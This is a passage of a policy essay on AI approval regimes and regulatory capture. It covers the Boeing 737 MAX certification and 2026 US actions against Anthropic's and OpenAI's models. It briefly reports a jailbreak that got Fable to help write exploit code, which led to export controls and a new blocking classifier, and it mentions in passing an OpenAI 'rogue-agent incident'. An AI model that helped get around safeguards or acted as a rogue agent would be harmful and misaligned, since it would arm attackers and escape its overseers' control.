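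An industry can also use regulation against a rival industry. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where longer rail journeys made trucks less of a threat, where farmers owned many trucks, and where the roads were good. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI could meet similar resistance. Schools, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and any of them might press a central regulator to hold it back.

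Stigler's theory has trouble explaining why regulation begins, because many industries have opposed new rules (ProMarket, 2021). It is more useful for explaining what happens once an agency exists. AI companies have both supported and opposed regulation. Altman, for example, supported government approval in 2023 but opposed it by 2025.

### Channels of influence

An approval agency gets much of its evidence from the company it is judging. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and in AI these are mostly the dominant companies, according to the legal paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). A company can benefit from this without lying, by choosing which tests to run and by keeping the discussion on technical details, where officials are weakest. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, a former congressional staffer compares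 this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

Officials may also hope to work for the companies they regulate. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so an official who refuses a release could offend a large share of possible employers. The prospect of a job can also do some good, because companies pay for expertise and this gives ambitious officials a reason to acquire it. But officials who leave take their contacts with them. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU AI Act.

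Industry funding gives companies another way to influence an agency. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that user fees from companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, then reports back on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. It also meets with the industry much more often than with the public. Axios reports that Hassabis models his proposed standards body for AI on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, so it would have the same weakness. Public funding avoids this problem only if legislators provide enough of it, because an agency that can't afford its own experts will rely on the companies' experts.

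Companies also help to write the rules. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors then have to spend money to catch up. Anthropic's framework would require system cards and risk reports, which the company already publishes. A practice that one company has tried is often a sensible place to start, but someone other than that company should check whether it is enough.

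Approval can protect large companies even if none of them tries to influence it, because much of the cost is the same for every company. Suppose getting models approved costs a developer $50 million a year in testing, security and legal work. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but 25% for one with revenue of $200 million, probably more than its profit. If the small developer left the market and all its customers moved to the large one, which keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, the large developer would gain $60 million a year. After paying for approval, it would still be $10 million a year better off than without the rule.

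Fixed costs matter less at the frontier. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a $50 million approval adds 5%. The same $50 million could ruin a company that adapts other people's models or gives its own away, if the law covers it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei's model for AI regulation is the FAA, and several of these channels contributed to the FAA's worst recent failure. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, explains how the FAA came to approve the aircraft.

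Boeing's own employees did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The FAA lets some manufacturers check that their designs meet its rules, using staff who stay on the company's payroll but act for the agency. This is meant to leave routine work to the company so that government engineers can concentrate on whatever is new or critical to safety. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Industry had helped to shape this system. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems with certification. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee then led a committee on the subject together, and the agency drew on its advice to expand delegation.

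The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

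Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train for the new one in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement might have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan.

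The FAA also missed the evidence that MCAS was dangerous. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency, and no rule required Boeing to. In 2015 one of these employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the increase in power.

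Boeing continued to withhold information after the aircraft was in service. In August 2017 it told its supplier that an alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing planned to fix the alert in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the fault until after the first crash.

The House committee blamed Boeing's lack of openness and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for instance on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. When the FAA later surveyed its safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

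Capture is only part of the explanation. An agency with no ties to Boeing could also have missed facts that Boeing kept from it. And American airlines had been very safe under delegation, with only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 on more than ten million flights a year. The committee thought this safety record had made the FAA and Boeing complacent. Both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, the rules allowed a company to keep a "catastrophic" test result from the agency.

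The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. It let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after changes to the design and pilot training. In December Congress passed a law that bars the FAA from delegating the certification of novel features in critical components, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that the law also requires manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks and tells the FAA to update its guidance on how pilots interact with aircraft. The law penalises anyone who interferes with the employees acting for the FAA, and authorises more than $75 million for technical staff. But it leaves delegation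 in place, as AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* noted.

Government auditors were still not convinced that the FAA could spot the next serious problem at Boeing. Their report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 recommendations, and the agency accepted all of them. In 2024 an expert panel made 53 more, including 44 for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*.

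An AI agency would be tempted to delegate even more than the FAA, because developers employ most of the people who understand the models. Anthropic's framework already relies on developers' own tests, and it requires a new system card for a new model only if the change is "material". A developer facing a launch date would have the same reason as Boeing to describe a new ability as a small improvement on an old one. The framework's outside evaluators would offer some protection that the 737 MAX lacked, but only if staff put the worrying results in the risk report.

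### What experts fear in AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most worked for universities, research organisations, think tanks or advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

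| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by framing which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most did not think American policy already reflected capture, though many were concerned about the industry's influence. The sample was small and not random, and the counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. No American agency had the power to approve AI models, so the experts could only guess how companies would treat one.

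Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), are more alarmed. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in news coverage of major AI events, most often attempts to shape the debate or get around existing laws. The methods resemble those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. But a count of attempts does not show how many succeeded. Wei and colleagues call industry influence "capture" only if it leads to a policy that goes against the public interest, which is much harder to demonstrate.

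### The charge against Anthropic

In public debate, people more often accuse AI companies of wanting too much regulation. In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had been the only major AI company to publicly support S.B. 53, California's transparency law. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

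In August 2026, Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Sacks answered that any AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He said it would handicap the United States against China.

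In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) concedes that large companies usually find it easier to comply with regulation. But he points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many rules for them, and that the public is better off with food safety laws than without. The comparison supports regulation in general better than it supports regulation of frontier AI, which has so few companies that losing one would matter much more.

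To judge Anthropic's proposal, it is more useful to ask who would pay for the rules, who would be exempt, and how often the agency would say no to Anthropic than to ask what the company's leaders really want. Outsiders cannot settle what they want, and knowing would not show whether the proposal is good, because a company that sincerely fears a catastrophe may propose rules that cripple its rivals, and a selfish one may propose a rule that the public needs. Sacks's motives are also open to question, since people who invest in start-ups may profit from light regulation.

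Anthropic's thresholds would protect most small firms. The developer with revenue of $200 million in the earlier example would pay nothing, unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But a developer that grew just past the $500 million revenue threshold while training a large enough model would have to pay the full $50 million, or about 10% of its revenue. A well-funded newcomer could cross the spending threshold before it had sold anything. The rules would therefore burden the mid-sized companies most likely to challenge Anthropic. Congress could reduce this problem by phasing in the requirements as a company grows.

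Sacks also overlooks the framework's optional limits on the agency's discretion, which would help large developers by keeping the agency weak. These limits are defensible because they make political abuse harder. But they would also make it harder for the agency to stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model, which is closer to what the experts in the 2024 interviews feared.

### Capture without an approver

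Companies can capture policy before an approval agency exists by influencing the government not to create one. Daniel Carpenter, whose work on FDA deadlines appeared in the last section, and David Moss of Harvard Business School allow for this in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Stigler had focused on industries that use strict rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter describes a "corrosive" form of capture, in which companies push to weaken or remove the rules that bind them. The two forms can occur together, since an industry can want strict rules for newcomers and weak ones for itself.

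AI companies were lobbying heavily before any American agency had the power to block a model's release. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of those in Washington, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In the same year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held were with industry. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

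Election spending followed. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in initial commitments. It favours a single national AI policy over a patchwork of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's frontier AI bill. Meta also set up its own political funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

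This spending shows that companies will try to influence AI policy whether or not an approval agency exists. Without an agency, they direct their efforts at legislators and the White House, which do not have to publish a technical justification for leaving a model alone. But the spending doesn't prove capture, any more than Anthropic's support for regulation does. Opponents of state laws reasonably argue that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most, and the industry does not always get its way. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although large technology companies had wanted one.

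Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak capture, in which industry influence makes regulation less useful but still better than none, and strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation. The FAA's oversight of Boeing was probably weakly captured. It failed terribly with the 737 MAX, but few passengers would prefer to fly in aircraft that only the manufacturer had to approve. An AI agency that approved whatever the largest developers submitted would be strongly captured, because it would impose costs on their rivals and give the public a false sense of safety.

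## How politicians can use approval: the United States in 2026

Politicians can also use the power of approval for their own purposes. An official who can delay a release can ask the developer for something in return for approving it promptly, such as a donation, a model whose answers are more favorable to the president, or help with government projects. The official does not have to make a threat, because the developer can work out how much a delay would hurt its business.

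Suppose a model will earn its developer $2 billion, spread evenly over a year, before a better one replaces it. If officials hold it back and a lawsuit takes six months, the developer loses $1 billion even if it wins. It would do better to grant any favour that costs less than $1 billion, whether or not the officials had a right to ask. If it had only an even chance of winning, it would pay up to $1.5 billion, because losing the case would cost it the other $1 billion. Many favours that politicians want would cost a developer almost nothing.

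The developer also has good reason to keep quiet, because the same officials will review its next model and might take longer if it complains publicly. The largest firms may even like the arrangement, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay on how the Trump administration governs. As long as they are confident of their access to the White House, they may gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from a comprehensive law. Such bargains leave little evidence, so the lack of a proven case is weak reassurance that none have been made. Outsiders can still ask whether officials treat similar companies alike and whether their demands are related to the risk.

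### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), it was nearly identical to the draft he had shelved in May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold to become "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

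The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to these partners, not before public release. Just Security points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may stay with partners alone, so everyone else could wait much longer than 30 days. An earlier plan allowed officials 90 days, which the industry objected was too long.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". But the order's disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department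 used one of them.

Early reactions to the order mostly concerned how much it would achieve. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short to find the risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* was more hopeful, because any workable approval system would need a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous.

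### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its account. Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to another country, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans could still legally use the models, but foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees could not. Anthropic had no reliable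 way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In the letter, Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The fullest defence came from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

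Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The statement did not mention an earlier request to withdraw the model. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

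Anthropic later tested its claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the controls did little to keep foreign users from getting this ability. But Anthropic was testing a claim made in its own defence, and officials may have worried less about these vulnerabilities than about what a broader jailbreak would unlock in the underlying model.

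According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Restricting one partner would have addressed that concern without taking Fable away from everyone.

Commerce loosened the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex, and let the company's foreign employees use it again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, in exchange,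 Anthropic agreed to look for security problems and fix them, help write standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. Lutnick said that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), but that word could mean almost anything.

Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. The company promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to help test them, set up teams to work on the government's priorities, and supply a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposals. All of it has a plausible connection to security, but it goes far beyond fixing the jailbreak, and Anthropic made these promises while officials were keeping its best product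 off the market. The company had filed confidentially to go public only weeks before, so it had a strong reason to avoid a long fight.

The repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the restored model censored basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks. The public lost access to the model for 18 days and got back a slightly less useful version with some protection against one technique.

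### OpenAI's delayed launch

OpenAI was preparing to release its GPT-5.6 models while Anthropic was still negotiating. Two White House offices, those for cybersecurity and for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer the models first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

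OpenAI complied on 26 June, the same day that Commerce partly released Mythos. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. The company said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, however, Sam Altman told his staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. The reported aim was to let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. No criteria for choosing the customers were public.

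The administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July, and OpenAI released the models to the public two days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to CNBC, and said OpenAI had made many changes. Outsiders don't know what the changes were, so they can't tell whether the 13-day delay made the models safer. But OpenAI evidently regarded cabinet members as the people to satisfy, although no law required their permission.

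### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. They finished on time, and on 4 August several technology companies went to Washington to go over the design. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone else.

Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied in the same article that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. He seems right, because a developer could cheat if it knew the test questions, but not if it knew only how long a review lasts, how officials choose partners or whom to ask for a second opinion.

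Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, even though the administration was already considering extending the framework to open models. The groups that signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative organisation that campaigns against regulation, to the Center for American Progress.

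Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its request also covered the legal authority behind the review and the identities of the trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, even after the September accord between the White House and the AI companies, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

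On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to supply. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials say disclosing classified material in the records could cause "grave damage to national security", and they also claim protection for confidential business information, presidential communications and legal advice. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

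According to the index, when officials were asked for the legal authority behind the review, they identified only a draft executive order from 24 May. The index also lists 28 messages that officials sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September, identifying the trusted partners they had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government was therefore vetting customers before the framework existed, and it continued afterwards. The names came from the labs' own customer lists, so officials were not necessarily choosing partners for political reasons. But because the lists are secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials refused a customer that the president disliked.

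### Security or punishment?

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step does. It says officials could call the review voluntary because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the executive branch now decides "which models may be released, when, and to whom". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold for danger.

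Defenders reply that the danger was real and that officials dealt with it quickly. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, told Semafor that the department had worked diligently "in just two weeks" to keep America ahead in AI while protecting its security. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in the opinion article *The Anthropic episode* that the affair was probably a security problem in need of better governance, though he says the response may have been misguided or disproportionate. Eighteen days is quick compared with the FDA's ten-month reviews, but drug companies know what the FDA requires before they apply, and the FDA does not usually begin a review by withdrawing a product from all its users.

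Several facts suggest that officials were genuinely worried about security. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Officials restored American institutions' access to Mythos first, and dropped the remaining controls once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique. They also held back OpenAI's model on similar grounds, so Anthropic was not their only target.

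There is also evidence that officials were hostile to Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge later found "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Officials left GPT-5.5 on sale, although Anthropic said that model could find the same vulnerabilities.

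Hegseth was pleased by the June letter, but he did not sign it and may not have caused it. Amazon's report most likely prompted the order, and bad relations probably made officials more willing to choose a harsh response. This is a guess, because the public knows Amazon's findings mainly through Anthropic's description of them, and officials have not explained why they rejected a narrower remedy. The reasons for the reversal are also unclear. Some outlets attributed it to industry criticism and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals, but The Next Web notes that this was analysis, not an official explanation.

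The known conditions look much better than the procedure, since none of them required a donation, a personal favour or a change in the political content of Anthropic's models. It is less clear whether officials treated the two companies alike. Anthropic faced a legal order and a global shutdown after its release, while OpenAI received a request before its release. The difference could reflect timing, since officials learned of the jailbreak only when people were already using Fable, or the administration's preference for one company. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, a commentary by lawyers in Just Security, observed that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat it saw, the steps needed to remove it and whether other models had the same weakness. The administration had a lot to gain from publishing this if its motive was honest.

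### What American law allows

The June letter relied on a tool that Commerce had mostly used for computer chips. The department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. These "is informed" letters usually concern particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of such a letter against an AI model unprecedented. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a congressional letter to the department about the possible consequences for the whole industry.

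It is doubtful whether the law reaches that far. One of the provisions that Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his letter applied to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies a deeper problem. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology, and someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

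Commerce could respond that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests that a single answer could also count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. But that argument would more easily justify restricting dangerous answers than banning all foreign access, and the letter referred only to the models themselves. Commerce has the strongest case for controlling the weights, since they are the technology, but a rule about weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, and officials needed some of those engineers to help fix the problem.

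Anthropic complied and negotiated. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a court to rule. Export law also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies, so a company that sues may have to rely on constitutional claims or show that the department plainly exceeded its powers.

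The main constitutional claim would be about free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that publication would endanger national security.

Whether this protection covers a model probably depends on what the developer releases. A paper explaining an algorithm is clearly speech, and courts would probably protect much of what people write with a model's help. Weights are harder to classify because nobody reads them and they mostly make a machine work. The closest precedent also concerned export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring him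 to get an export licence was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the question remained open.

Even if releasing a model is speech, Congress could probably require approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed a government to review films before release only if it decided quickly, bore the burden of justifying a ban and gave the distributor a prompt ruling from a judge. The June letter had none of these protections. Lutnick imposed the requirement "until further notice" and left Anthropic to apply for permission. A statute with a short deadline and fast access to a judge would be much more likely to survive a court challenge, especially if officials could test only whether a model can help an attacker, not which opinions it expresses.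 Without a statute, courts would probably also ask whether Congress had meant to give the executive such power over a major industry.

Informal pressure is harder to challenge. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that a state commission had censored books by sending distributors lists of objectionable titles and hinting at prosecution, although it had no power to ban anything. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held unanimously that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike. A secret demand that a model flatter the president would be an obvious candidate for this rule. The request to OpenAI fits it less clearly, because as far as anyone knows it concerned the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI also chose to cooperate, and officials can say they only asked.

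In practice a developer has to bring the case itself, and as the earlier example shows, it may prefer to pay up to $1 billion and keep quiet. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that suspects unfair treatment under the August framework also can't point to published criteria that officials ignored, or find out how officials treated a rival.

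### How registration became approval in China

China's approval system began as a registration requirement. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion had to register it with the internet regulator within ten working days after launching the service. The generative AI measures of August 2023 added a security assessment but still called the process registration. In practice, officials began testing models before the public could use them, and companies could not launch until they had completed the process. American critics say the US government has also created an approval system without calling it one.

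Political content was part of the Chinese review from the start. The 2023 measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state or damages national unity. A technical standard published in early 2024 turned these principles into tests. A company must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with political violations. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. To stop companies from blocking every sensitive topic, the standard includes another 500 questions, some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

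Approval has not stopped Chinese companies from building models. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. But each company that wants to reach the Chinese public must train its model to handle politics as the government wishes. It must also follow rules on privacy, discrimination and commercial secrets that are similar to those in many democracies.

Nothing in the public record suggests that American officials have made similar demands. The Center for American Progress fears that they could do so secretly as a condition of release, and cites President Trump's order against "woke AI" as a warning. That order covers only models that the federal government buys. American developers also have protections that Chinese ones lack. Anthropic publicly disputed the case against Fable while it was still negotiating, and Altman called OpenAI's limited launch "bad news"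 when he announced it. But the Chinese government has published the standard that models have to meet, so Chinese developers are better informed than American ones on that point.

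## When the government deploys AI itself

A government that approves AI products will also want to use them. Soldiers want help finding targets, spies want to read more intercepted messages, police want to identify faces, and benefit offices want to process claims with fewer staff. In the United States, the National Security Agency has both roles. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409, and its staff break into foreign computers to gather intelligence. According to news reports, the agency began using Anthropic's Mythos in about April 2026, some weeks before the order.

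An agency that both uses and approves AI models could be biased toward approving a model or toward delaying it. Officials keen to use a model may overlook its faults. They may also want to keep it from everyone else for a while, because spies can exploit a software flaw the model finds only until someone repairs it. But people who work with a model every day learn things about it that a tester with 30 days would miss, so completely separating the users from the judges would waste that knowledge.

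### A customer with unusual powers

Claimants wrongly accused of fraud by a benefit office have nowhere else to apply, whereas a bank that made the same mistake would lose some customers to other banks. The office can also make claimants use its software, and it can often collect what they supposedly owe by taking their tax refunds.

Governments also have legal protection that companies lack. People can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many lawsuits over officials' negligence but excludes claims over policy decisions and wartime combat. Officials can also classify information about their failures. An OpenAI employee who leaked details of one of the company's rogue-agent incidents might have lost their job, but someone who leaked a classified report on a military AI failure could go to prison.

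Companies, however, escape some of the pressures on governments. Voters can dismiss a government, legislators can summon its ministers, auditors can examine its accounts, and journalists can request its documents. American officials must also respect constitutional rights to free speech and a fair hearing, which private firms generally do not have to do. The theory of externalities predicts that firms will tend to ignore harm to strangers, but a minister who does so is failing in the government's duty to protect even people who pay it nothing.

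These pressures work best when a mistake hurts many voters at once or someone who can afford good lawyers, as Anthropic could in its dispute with the Pentagon. Most people on unemployment benefit cannot afford them.

### The Pentagon's demand

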